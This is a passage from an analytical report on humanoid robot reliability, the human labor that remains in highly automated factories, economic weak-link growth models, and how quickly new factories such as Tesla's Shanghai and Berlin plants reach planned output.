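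Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a non-humanoid robot that unloads boxes from trailers, has done the most paid work. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026) reports that all versions together have worked more than 100,000 hours and moved tens of millions of boxes. Those totals imply an average of hundreds of boxes an hour. The newest version can move up to 1,000 an hour, depending on the boxes' weight and how neatly they are stacked. Its vision system recognizes most packages without programming.

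Atlas and Optimus, perhaps the two best-known humanoids, have done much less. Atlas is learning to sort car parts into the order in which the line will need them (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). In November 2026 Boston Dynamics was also sending it to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world testing there (The Korea Daily, 2026, *Boston Dynamics Atlas*). Musk said in January 2025 that he was confident several thousand Optimus robots would be doing useful things by the end of that year. A year later he told investors that Tesla was not using the robot in its factories "in a material way" (Electrek, 2026).

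| Robot | Task | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, in 30 homes | Tidying, folding towels, making beds | Developer's test | 56 percent of whole tasks |
| Tesla Optimus | Basic factory tasks | Development | No material use as of January 2026 |
| Atlas, at Hyundai | Sorting parts into assembly order | Training | Factory use planned from 2028 |
| Figure 02, at BMW | Loading sheet metal for welding | Pilot | 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts; targets but no success rate |
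| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Loading nuts | Pilot | 90.2 percent over three hours, at 76 seconds a cycle |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Loading nuts | Pilot | 98 percent, without a cycle time |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Sorting console panels, folding parts bins | Pilot | 90 percent for each |
| Galaxy General, at CATL | Handling and picking materials | Production | Replaced workers, according to its maker |
| Zhiyuan, at SAIC-GM | Work on a battery line | Production | About two seconds per unit |
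| Stretch | Unloading boxes | Commercial product | More than 100,000 hours, up to 1,000 boxes an hour |

Almost all these figures come from companies that make or use the robots, and companies choose which results to publish. Denain and Rivière judged in April 2026 that most humanoids still couldn't do much useful work and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

### Moving parts is easier than fitting them

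The factory jobs in the table are mostly picking something up and putting it somewhere else. At both BMW and Xiaomi, the humanoid loaded parts into a conventional machine, which did the welding or tightening. These jobs matter because people spend a lot of time on them, but they are quite different from the final assembly work that earlier machines failed at.

Six numbers describe a rigid part's position and angle, and a camera can usually measure all of them. The job is done once the part sits in its fixture. A hose is harder to fit because it changes shape as soon as the robot touches it, and the robot's fingers hide the end of the hose just as it goes over the pipe. Whether it has gone on far enough depends on a force that a camera can't measure, so a bad fit may look exactly like a good one. GM found the hose leaks on its V6 engines in warranty records, after customers had driven the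 cars.

Xiaomi's sorting of console panels falls between the two kinds of work. The panels are flexible, and TechNode describes the job as the first in which a humanoid handled flexible parts continuously for a long period in a car factory. But the robot only sorts the panels, and it fails one time in ten. Figure's robots also handle soft things when they fold towels and make beds, but in that work an error of a centimeter or a delay of a minute doesn't matter.

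Robotic arms at Hyundai's Georgia plant lift doors and engine blocks and bolt parts into place, according to *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (Hansen, 2026). The plant has over 300 robots in general assembly, where most car plants might have 30, but workers still wrestle seat belts into position and make sure that buttons snap in properly.

The carmakers' plans follow the same division. After its pilot with Figure's robots, BMW gave the next model a logistics job, arranging parts in sequence, rather than moving on to assembly (Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*). In Leipzig, Germany, it is testing a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon for use in battery and component production (The Robot Report). Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into its own and Kia's factories over the next few years. They will start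 by sequencing parts in Georgia in 2028, and Hyundai aims to extend their work to assembly by 2030.

Hyundai's dates are informative because the company owns Atlas's maker and has reason to sound optimistic. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, robots can do most manual tasks by the end of 2027. Under Hyundai's schedule, Atlas would not yet have begun sorting parts in regular production by then. But carmakers plan years ahead and tend to be careful with their production lines, and the 2030 target could prove too conservative if AI models improve. Figure's home trials improved from 9 to 56 percent because of a change in training data, which a company can make without designing a new robot.

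Some current restrictions on robots would disappear in a factory without people. BMW needed its barriers to protect workers, and Lu points out that robots working near people often have to slow down, which reduces output. The same robots could run at full speed in a lights-out factory, so their pace in today's mixed plants may understate how fast they could work there.

### What 99 percent means on a line

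Suppose a product needs 100 tasks, each of which either succeeds or leaves a fault. If each task succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 37 percent of products will have no faults (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). The table gives results for other success rates on the 100-station line described earlier, which makes 60 units an hour.

| Success rate per task | Units without a fault | Faults per hour |
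|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 13 percent | 120 |
| 99 percent | 37 percent | 60 |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 6 |
| 99.99 percent | 99 percent | 0.6 |

The first row uses Xiaomi's success rate for nuts. If the robot instead succeeded 90 percent of the time, the rate Xiaomi reports for sorting panels, only about one unit in 38,000 would be free of faults. The gap between 90 and 99.9 percent is much larger than it looks, because to close it the robot has to fail a hundred times less often.

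Xiaomi's failure rate at the nut station fell from 9.8 to 2 percent in four months, almost a factor of five. At that pace, it would reach 0.1 percent in another seven or eight months and 0.01 percent in a little over a year. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend. Engineers tend to find the common causes of failure first, and each of the rarer ones may need its own solution. The robot may also have changed. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* links the results to a new machine, and Xiaomi did not say which robot model reached 98 percent success, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better software.

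High reliability is also slow to prove. Xiaomi's robot made only about 142 attempts in March, so its true success rate could have been anywhere from roughly 84 to 94 percent. A company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 76 seconds each, that takes 63 hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts, or more than 600 hours. Figure's robots made about 30,000 loads at BMW, enough to measure reliability at the level a long production line needs, but their success rate is not available.

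### When the robot notices its own mistakes

Workers at Xiaomi's nut station succeed about 99 percent of the time. If building a car took 100 tasks with that success rate and nobody corrected the failures, 63 percent of cars would have a fault. Car plants can tolerate a failure rate of about 1 percent because a worker who feels that a nut hasn't caught will try again, and inspectors find many of the remaining faults. A robot could also try again if it knew when it had failed.

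Let p be the chance that an attempt fails, d the share of failures that the robot notices, and r the share of its second attempts that succeed. The chance that the task still isn't right after one retry is

p × (1 − d × r)

With p at 1 percent, a robot that detects 90 percent of its failures and nearly always succeeds on the second try leaves about 0.11 percent of tasks undone. Retrying raises its success rate from 99 to almost 99.9 percent, even though it is no better at the task itself. The next table shows the results for the line with 100 tasks and 60 units an hour. A hidden fault is a failure that the robot does not detect, and a call for help is a failure that it detects but cannot correct.

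| Failures noticed | Retries that succeed | Units with no fault and no call | Hidden faults per hour | Calls for help per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37 percent | 60 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 6 | 0.5 |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 99 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent | 0.6 | 30 |

Better detection quickly improves results, but retrying can't fix failures that the robot doesn't detect. A robot that misses one failure in ten will still leave a hidden fault in one task out of 1,000, however often it retries. The problem is worst with hoses and wiring, where robots have the most trouble telling whether they have succeeded. Sheet metal is easier, because a camera or a sensor in the fixture can check all three parts before the welding starts.

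The last row describes failures with a lasting cause. If a nut has a damaged thread, the second attempt will probably fail like the first. The robot then needs to do something different, such as throwing the nut away and taking another, and a model trained only on successful demonstrations may not have learned to do this. With 30 one-minute calls an hour, a technician would be busy half the time. On a line with no spare stock between stations, 60 units would take about 90 minutes.

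Retries also take time. If each task takes 40 seconds of a 60-second cycle, a second attempt would overrun the cycle by 20 seconds. With a 99 percent success rate per attempt, at least one of the 100 stations would need a retry in 63 percent of cycles. If all the stations have to wait for the slowest, 60 units would take about 73 minutes instead of 60, so the line would lose about a sixth of its output even if every retry worked. A robot that finished in 25 seconds could retry within the cycle and lose almost nothing. Speed can therefore partly make up for unreliability, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the cycle each attempt takes.

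Figure's targets for its robot at BMW were a 99 percent success rate and zero human interventions. At about 240 loads per shift, a 99 percent success rate allows two or three bad loads. To avoid interventions, the robot had to either correct those loads itself or do considerably better than 99 percent. It had 37 seconds to load three parts, which might have been enough time to pick up one part again, but not to repeat the whole load.

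### Are the hands good enough?

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* argues that poor dexterity will limit what humanoids can do. A human hand can move in 20 to 27 independent ways, but many joints in a robot hand move only together, which restricts its grips. Motors also produce less force for their size than muscles do. People easily combine touch and vision, while robots approach human precision only under controlled conditions. Robots need billions of simulated attempts to master a narrow task, and what they learn transfers poorly to other tasks. McKinsey expects humanoids to do only simple, repetitive jobs until both their hands and their control improve.

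Some of these objections have less force in a factory. Conditions on a production line are about as controlled as they get. A company needs to run a billion simulated attempts only once, because it can copy the trained model to every robot it owns. Figure's results in unfamiliar homes also suggest that transfer is improving, but the limitations of the hand itself remain.

Denain and Rivière reply that good software can make up for simple grippers, and they base this on the work of Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots. Binder's example of amputees who work with hooks also supports this view.

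But robot makers are paying for better hands. Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, according to *BMW Expands Factory Use of Humanoid Robots* (Zino 2026). The cameras let the robot see what its fingers would otherwise hide. Xiaomi's robot uses touch to correct its grip. Lambert reports that a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest hardware problems, along with custom gears that the company does not yet trust. These companies would save a great deal of money if simple grippers and good software were enough, so their choices are evidence that touch matters. But they are building general-purpose robots for homes as well as factories, and a machine that only fits hoses might need much simpler hands.

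Durability may prove a greater obstacle than dexterity. The forearm was the part that failed most often in Figure's robots at BMW, because engineers had to pack motors, electronics and wiring into a small space that gets hot. Figure then redesigned the wrist's electronics to remove a circuit board and the moving cables. Before Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies, Musk wants to make sure that it doesn't wear out after a month of use, according to Lambert. If hands lasted only a month, a line with 100 two-handed robots would need nearly seven new hands a day. If they lasted three years, it would need one every five or six days. Better software can reduce wear only a little, by making the hands grip more gently.

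Battery life is a smaller problem. McKinsey reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, well short of a shift. According to IT之家, Atlas runs for about four hours and can change its own battery. A robot that stays at one station could draw power through a cable.

Price is a more serious obstacle. McKinsey estimates that current prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 each and that the price must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for them to compete widely with human labor. Binder's example of a robot that pays for itself in six weeks assumes that the price has already fallen to $30,000 and that the robot works around the clock at a person's pace. A $150,000 robot working at 56 percent of full pace, as Figure's totals imply, would take about a year to pay for itself, not counting the cost of replacement robot hands or of staff to respond when it calls for help.

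## How much human work remains in the most automated factories, and would it cap growth?

One production line at Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing needs about 220 workers by the company's own figures, despite the plant's reputation for running without people. That is about a quarter of the labor per phone on a conventional line. If people in every industry still had to do a quarter of the work, output could grow about fourfold without more workers. In replying to this kind of worry about a limit on growth, Binder assumes that people would do a much smaller share of the work, one task in twenty, and the reply depends on what the displaced workers can do next.

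### A phone plant with "no workers"

Xiaomi opened the plant in 2024 in Changping, a district of Beijing. Its founder, Lei Jun, said in a video quoted by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated", though the quotation doesn't specify which processes are key. Others left out that qualification. In October 2026 the Indian businessman Harsh Goenka posted that the plant had no workers on the shop floor and made a phone every second. ChinaTechNews' *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) reported the post and attributed to Xiaomi itself the claim that there are no production workers on the floor. Xiaomi had encouraged such claims. According to All About Industries, the company often called the plant a "Dark Factory" at first.

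*Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) describes people loading components into the first machines and moving finished phones to the packaging equipment. The machines place components on circuit boards, test up to 40 boards at a time, add cushioning and steel plates, fit the back cover and check the phone for water resistance. Robots carry the phones between stages.

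In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, an account of a tour the company arranged, Schmidt adds that workers clean camera lenses under a microscope and that technicians step in when the control system sounds an alarm. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* lists supervision and maintenance among the jobs people still do. A group from Tsinghua University visited in April 2025 and saw equipment that automates some maintenance, but the university claimed only that this reduces the need for human oversight.

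Xiaomi says the line is 81 percent automated. It also gave Schmidt a comparison with a conventional line. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows, assuming that all the employees work at the same time.

| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 450 | 220 |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Length | 600 meters | 310 meters |
| Hours of labor per phone | 1.5 | 0.37 |

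If both totals cover three shifts, both results in the last row are a third as large, and Xiaomi's line still uses 24 percent as much labor per phone. Xiaomi says it can convert a line to a new model in ten hours, compared with a week before, so the gain didn't reduce flexibility. But a company that wants to impress visitors can compare its line with an unusually labor-intensive one. The figures also leave out the people at other companies who make the phones' components.

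Multiplying 220 by the plant's 11 lines would not reliably give its total workforce. At 600 phones an hour, two lines running nonstop would make more than 10 million phones a year, which is roughly the capacity Xiaomi gives for the whole plant. Most of the lines must therefore be slower than the one in the comparison or stand idle much of the time. Goenka's figure of one phone a second would amount to about 32 million a year.

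### Machine tools and iron ore

Shenyang Machine Tool's workshops matter more to an industrial explosion than a phone plant does, because machine tools make the parts of other machines. Xinhua's *探访“黑灯工厂”* (2026) describes one of these workshops at ten at night, with hardly anyone in sight. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centers, where robotic arms picked them up and clamped them in place. The company has converted three workshops so far.

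Wang Xianchun, who heads a section there, told Xinhua that one person used to look after at most one or two machines and had to load them by hand. He said production efficiency had since risen by 50 percent. If he meant output per worker, two-thirds of the labor per part remains, which is a lot for a workshop with no workers in it. If he meant output per machine, the figure doesn't show how much labor remains, and the article gives no headcount. It does mention an AI system that monitors parts of the plant for people smoking, so some people must go there. The visit was also late in the day, and people may set up the night's jobs earlier.

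At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, operators still run the process, but from a control center two kilometers away. Robots inspect and clean the plant while two large ball mills, rotating drums filled with steel balls, grind the ore. Xinhua reports that robots and automated equipment do everything from raw material to finished product, but again gives no number of staff. It describes normal operation, but when a mill's lining wears out, somebody has to go inside and replace it. Doing that from the control center would take a very capable robot.

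Oil refineries have divided the work in much the same way for decades. Hardly anyone touches the oil. A few operators watch the process from a control room, while mechanics, electricians and inspectors spend their days on the pumps, valves and pipes. Every few years a refinery shuts down whole units for an overhaul and brings in large crews of contractors.

AI will probably take over control-room work before repairs. Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, and an Ansteel operator already works remotely. The mechanics work on site, and they would be most of the people left in a plant with AI operators.

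### Robots per worker

Most factories have far fewer robots than these famous examples suggest. The International Federation of Robotics measures robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reports the federation's latest figures, for 2025, and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) adds the figure for Sweden.

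| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| Sweden | 392 | 26 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

China's density rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the European Union's rose by about 35 percent. If China kept up its pace, it would reach South Korea's present level in a little over nine years. South Korea's figure has fallen from 1,220 in the federation's previous release, *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, more likely because the data changed than because Korean manufacturers scrapped one robot in eight.

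Robot density is a poor measure of how much human work remains. If each robot did the work of three people, which is only a guess, robots would do about a quarter of manufacturing work in South Korea and 4 percent worldwide. But the federation counts only industrial robots, and other machines save labor too. A refinery can have almost no robots and still need very few people to make its product.

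### If people still do one task in twenty

Binder's estimate of twentyfold growth follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 20 equal tasks, with five workers on each. Machines take over 19 of the tasks and can do as much of each as anyone wants. The 95 displaced workers join the five who do the last task. Twenty times as many people now do it, so output can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more workers.

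Twentyfold growth takes 4.3 doublings. At Binder's rate of 1.2 years per doubling, that would take about five years. If people consume part of the output, each doubling takes 2.2 years and the total rises to nine or ten. Neither estimate includes the years of rebuilding needed before an economy can grow that fast. Binder expects that people will probably have learned to automate the remaining tasks by the end of this growth.

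He also argues that factories could multiply just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because the growing part of the economy he describes consists of construction, machining, assembly and similar work. He even thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories during the boom.

The weak point is the assumption that the 95 workers can do the last task. If that task is repairing high-voltage equipment, an accountant may need years of training. Instructions from an AI system could shorten the training considerably, though a mistake can kill the trainee. If none of the 95 could learn the job, the same five people would still be doing it and output couldn't grow.

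### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) forecasts much slower growth. It calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links."

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of the others. When σ is zero, it can't do so at all, just as extra doors can't make up for a car's missing wire harness. At 0.5 the economy can partly adjust, for example by making more products that contain little wiring. As long as σ is below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite.

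Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Their January draft used 0.5, near the middle of published estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labor. They point out that the true figure for substitution between tasks should be the same or lower, because those estimates include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines. The draft also includes some evidence from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If more computing could easily replace everything else, that share would have risen.

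To find the ceiling on output, let s be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose that machines do all the others without limit. Assume too that every task is equally important and that people start out equally good at all of them. If displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to this multiple of its starting level:

s^(−σ/(1−σ))

If they can all move, each remaining task gets 1/s times as many workers. Multiplying by 1/s gives

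s^(−1/(1−σ))

The next table gives the ceilings when people do 5 percent of tasks, including cases where only some of the displaced workers can move.

| Displaced workers who can do the remaining tasks | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| One in ten | 2.9 | 10 | 58 |
| Half | 10.5 | 38 | 210 |
| All | 20 | 72 | 400 |

Binder's twentyfold growth assumes that σ is zero, which is cautious, and that every worker can move, which is optimistic. If only one in ten can move, the ceiling falls from twentyfold to 2.9-fold, or about one and a half doublings.

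The highest ceilings are also hard to approach. At σ = 0.5, if all workers move to the tasks that still need people, raising output to 200 times its starting level would require machines to do 380 times as much of the automated work. An economy would run into limits on oil or land well before that, so the difference between ceilings of 72 and 400 has little practical importance.

Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which 5 percent of tasks are never automated. Their formula assumes that workers stay in their current tasks, and at their value of σ it gives a gain of 3.6 times. The January draft also has a formula for the same workforce concentrating on fewer tasks, which gives a gain of 72 times. Jones and Tonetti's assumptions therefore permit more growth than Binder claims when workers can move between tasks.

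Their forecast is slow mostly because they expect automation to take a long time. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, their model produces infinite income around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, but the result means growth becomes explosive once machines take over the last weak links.

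To measure the historical pace, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines were doing in each decade. They call this measurement heroic and warn that their numbers may change. They estimate that machines took over about 2.4 percent of the remaining human tasks in the car industry each year between 1987 and 2017, a rate that halves the human share every 29 years. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2 percent, which halves it every 16 to 17 years. Xiaomi reports a cut to 24 percent of the labor per phone, which would take 34 years at the computer industry's rate. Labor per phone isn't the same as a share of tasks, and the best new plant is always far ahead of its industry, but the comparison suggests that history may be a poor guide to how fast companies could automate if they built everything anew.

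Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios it discusses, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones allows, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, enough to double output every 2.6 years.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. Binder's example illustrates this. When machines do ten of the 20 tasks, output can only double. Automating the nineteenth task raises the ceiling from ten times the original output to 20 times. A company that automates 81 percent of its work has therefore gained much less than one might expect, and forecasts of rapid growth depend on automating the last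 few tasks, where GM and Tesla had the most trouble.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that people never take a task back from a machine, but Tesla's workers did so in 2018. A few such reversals hardly matter over the periods of a decade or more that Jones and Tonetti study, but they could matter a good deal in an economy that is supposed to double every year.

### Machines that need people to maintain them

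Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring, which is a kind of installation, maintenance and repair work, would slow an industrial explosion. If people kept all maintenance and repair work, about 6 percent of tasks by Binder's figures, and every displaced worker could do it, output could grow at most about 17-fold at σ = 0.

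That figure is still too high, because it is based only on the machines that exist now. Binder already allows for maintenance to grow in step with output, so that 20 times the output needs 20 times the repairs. But replacing workers with robots means using more machines to produce the same output, and the robots need repairs too.

Suppose that in the economy with 100 workers, the last five maintain the existing equipment and 95 robots replace everyone else. The next table shows the results for different numbers of robots per technician, assuming σ is zero and all the displaced workers can become technicians.

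| Robots per technician | Technicians for 95 robots | All human workers needed for the original output | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots need no human upkeep | 0 | 5 | 20 times |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 17 times |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 times |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 7 times |

The ratios in the table are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Schmidt writes that Xiaomi developed about 4,000 machines for its phone production. That is 18 machines per employee if they are all on one line, but fewer than two if they are spread over 11 similar lines. Many of those employees do other work, so each technician would look after more machines than that, but most of the machines are probably much simpler than a humanoid. A robot that works around the clock could also replace several people, leaving fewer robots to maintain, though each would wear out sooner.

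Rapid growth also requires people to install robots. To double the number of robots in a year, technicians have to install as many as there were at the start. If each robot takes one technician two weeks, installing 95 takes almost four technicians a year. With 20 robots per technician, the economy then needs between 13 and 14 human workers for its original output, and the ceiling falls from ten times to a little over seven. A faster-growing economy has more installation work for its size, while a factory that has been running for years has hardly any. The headcount at a mature plant such as Xiaomi's therefore probably understates the human work in an economy full of new plants.

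Companies could raise the ceiling again in several ways. AI could diagnose most faults before a technician arrived. Engineers could design robots whose hands and motors come off in a minute, so that one robot could replace another's broken part and send it to a central workshop. If robots learned to do all the repairs and installation, this limit would disappear. Even a sevenfold ceiling leaves room for almost three doublings, so the remaining human work is a much weaker objection to the start of an industrial explosion than to the later stages, when output is supposed to grow a hundredfold or more.

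The labor market could slow growth well before output reached the ceiling. If each technician can look after 20 robots and the number of robots doubles every year, the number of technicians has to double too. Half of the technicians would then have been in the job for less than a year, and about half of the robots they maintained would be less than a year old.

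## How long does a new factory take to reach its planned output?

The factories those technicians worked in would also be new, and new factories often make much less than their owners planned. Tesla's plant near Berlin was still at about 40 percent of its capacity 11 months after its first deliveries. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study for the research organization RAND, found that plants with at least one new process step averaged 66 percent of planned output seven to twelve months after starting up, while plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent. The speed of an industrial explosion would therefore depend partly on what share of its factories were the first of their kind rather than copies.

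### Building the shell, installing the equipment and ramping up

Builders first put up the shell of a factory. Engineers then install and test the equipment, often starting before the builders have finished. The ramp-up comes last.

Tesla's Shanghai factory is the usual example of speed. Binder writes that Tesla built it in 168 days, and Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. If both counts start on the same day, Tesla made its first trial cars only about ten weeks after finishing the building. Denain and Rivière say a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing plant can be quicker, as when Ford switched a plant of 3 million square feet in Louisville from combustion to electric cars in eight to ten months.

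Better construction methods won't help much if the machines arrive late. Binder gives delivery times of a few weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for some specialized equipment.

A trial car shows that each station can do its task once, but planned output requires every station to do it about once a minute, all day. Fast construction is poor evidence that a plant will reach that rate, because builders can put up a badly designed plant as quickly as a good one. Merrow and colleagues report that design errors rarely delay construction and usually become apparent only at start-up. Across the plants they studied, longer projects tended to have slightly lower output, but the correlation (−0.28) accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in output and disappeared once they controlled for new technology.

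The plants took an average of 24 months to build and seven months to start up, twice the three and a half months that the owners had planned. Most finished start-up within four months, so a few very troubled plants must have pulled up the average. Companies had spent an average of 14 months defining each project and 20 months on engineering, though some of the engineering overlapped with construction. A company that copies an existing plant can skip much of that work, and AI engineers could shorten the rest.

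### Shanghai and Berlin

Shanghai was Tesla's second attempt at producing the Model 3. According to Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020), production began less than ten months after groundbreaking, and the company credited lessons from launching the car in the United States. Shanghai's layout was also simpler than Fremont's, with one final assembly area instead of two.

In December 2019, the manufacturing director of Tesla's Shanghai plant said it was making more than 1,000 cars a week, a rate that had taken Fremont months to reach (Fortune, 2019). But a few days later Tesla announced that Shanghai had made just under 1,000 saleable cars in total, so it can't have kept up that pace for long. Tesla added that the plant had shown it could run at more than 3,000 cars a week. That figure excluded battery packs, a large omission because battery modules had caused the worst delay in the American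 ramp-up.

The table tracks both plants over time. The 2020 figure is an annual capacity converted to a weekly rate, and the September 2022 figure is a month's output converted the same way.

| Plant and date | Cars per week | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, December 2019 | 1,000 | Manager's statement |
| Shanghai, January 2020 | 3,000 | Demonstrated rate, without battery packs |
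| Shanghai, fall of 2020 | 4,800 | Capacity for the Model 3 |
| Shanghai, June 2022 | 17,000 | Output of two models |
| Shanghai, September 2022 | 18,700 | Average output over the month |
| Berlin, June 2022 | 1,000 | Announced milestone |
| Berlin, October 2022 | 2,000 | Announced milestone |
| Berlin, December 2022 | 3,000 | Announced milestone |
| Berlin, February 2023 | 4,000 | Announced milestone |

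Tesla's Shanghai factory had an initial capacity of 150,000 cars a year, or about 2,900 a week. By the fall of 2020, Tesla had raised it to 250,000 a year and added a third shift (*TSLA Q3 2020 Update*, 2020). A company is unlikely to add a shift to a line that is still failing badly, so the plant probably met its original plan within its first year.

Tesla kept expanding its Shanghai plant after that. Reuters (2022) reported that the plant had been making 17,000 cars a week since mid-June and that Tesla was aiming for 22,000, a plan delayed by a two-month COVID lockdown. Tesla stopped most work on the Model Y line for two weeks to upgrade it and planned similar changes to the Model 3 line over 20 days. Based on figures in BNN Bloomberg, Tesla would lose as many as 22,000 cars of Model Y output during the upgrade but make 3,000 more each week afterward, so it would make up the loss in about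 seven weeks. The plant then made about 80,000 cars in September, according to InsideEVs, or roughly 85 percent of its new maximum. Reuters (2022) reported that month that Tesla had decided to hold the plant at about 93 percent, so the shortfall may not reflect any trouble with the machines.

Growth at Tesla's Shanghai plant also relied on people, with a third shift in 2020 and a larger workforce in 2022. The plant shows that a second factory can ramp up quickly, but not that a fully automated one could.

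Tesla's Berlin factory increased production much more slowly, even though it made the Model Y, which Tesla was already producing at Fremont and Shanghai. Nearly three months after opening, it reached 1,000 cars a week, about 10 percent of its capacity of 500,000 a year. Fortune (2022) reported that Musk complained of "a ton of expense and hardly any output". The dates for the later milestones come from InsideEVs' *Tesla Giga Berlin Production Rate Reached 4,000 Model Y Per Week* (2023).

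Tesla wanted its Berlin plant and its new Texas plant to each make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2022. Each reached 3,000 that December, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Giga Berlin reached 3,000 electric cars per week* (2022). Berlin first made 5,000 in a week some months after that deadline, when Texas was only at 4,000 (InsideEVs' *Tesla's Giga Texas Builds 4,000 Model Ys Per Week For First Time*).

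Several things could explain why Berlin's ramp-up differed from Shanghai's. Parts were scarce worldwide in 2022. Fortune also mentions new techniques, such as casting the front and rear of the car's body, which would have made Berlin less of a copy of Shanghai. And Tesla was starting two plants at once, so it could apply little of what it learned at one to the other. Berlin still shows that solving one ramp-up doesn't guarantee that the next will go smoothly.

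### What each new step costs

Merrow and colleagues offer better evidence than a comparison of two car plants. They collected data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used some new technology. For the 43 with production records, they compared each plant's average output seven to twelve months after start-up with the output it was designed for.

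| Plants | Number | Average share of planned output |
|---|---|---|
| No new process steps | 9 | 94 percent |
| One or more new steps | 34 | 66 percent |
| Processing liquids or gases | 28 | 84 percent |
| Processing solids | 15 | 49 percent |
| All | 43 | 72 percent |

When companies decided whether to build a plant, they usually assumed it would reach 85 to 95 percent of its planned output. Just over half of the plants fell short of 85 percent, and nearly a quarter produced half of their planned output or less. Many in that last group never recovered, and their owners permanently lowered their expectations.

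Each additional new step reduced output by about 9.7 percentage points, after adjusting for the other causes in the study's statistical model. A step is a unit that makes one physical or chemical change to the material. It counted as new if no company had used it commercially, even if it had worked in a small pilot plant.

The number of new steps predicted output better than their share of the plant or of its cost. Merrow and colleagues attribute this to the steps' dependence on one another. If any major unit fails, part or all of the plant stops, so a cheap new unit can reduce output as much as an expensive one. Adding more proven steps or connecting them in a new way made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for very long production lines, provided that most of their machines are mature.

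The study also offers evidence on how far simulation could replace experience. Engineers size a plant's equipment with equations for the flow of heat and materials through each step, using numbers taken from earlier plants or calculated from theory. Other things equal, output was about 33 percentage points higher when all the numbers came from earlier plants than when they all came from theory. These engineers were working in the 1960s and 1970s, so modern computers and AI could narrow this gap a great deal. But theory was especially weak for solids, and any industrial explosion would have to expand mines, smelters and other plants that handle them.

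A few of the study's numbers are inconsistent. Merrow and colleagues report that output averaged 63 percent in months seven to nine and improved only marginally afterward, which can't produce an average of 72 percent for the whole half-year. The difference between plants with and without new steps is more reliable, because the two groups' averages do combine to give 72 percent.

Robot factories differ from chemical plants in that they can hold spare parts between stations, and engineers can often replace one machine without redesigning the rest. The 9.7-point penalty is therefore a rough guide at best. The pattern still closely resembles GM's experience, including its cause. Merrow and colleagues found that companies often introduced several new steps in a plant when they could have tried each one separately.

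### Learning takes production time

*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, by Terwiesch and Bohn, treats the ramp-up as a time when the company does not yet understand its own process. Engineers learn by running experiments, which interrupt normal production. Early learning is worth the most because the plant benefits from it for longest. But lost production also costs the most early on, when a new product often sells at its highest price. Running the line faster produces more defects.

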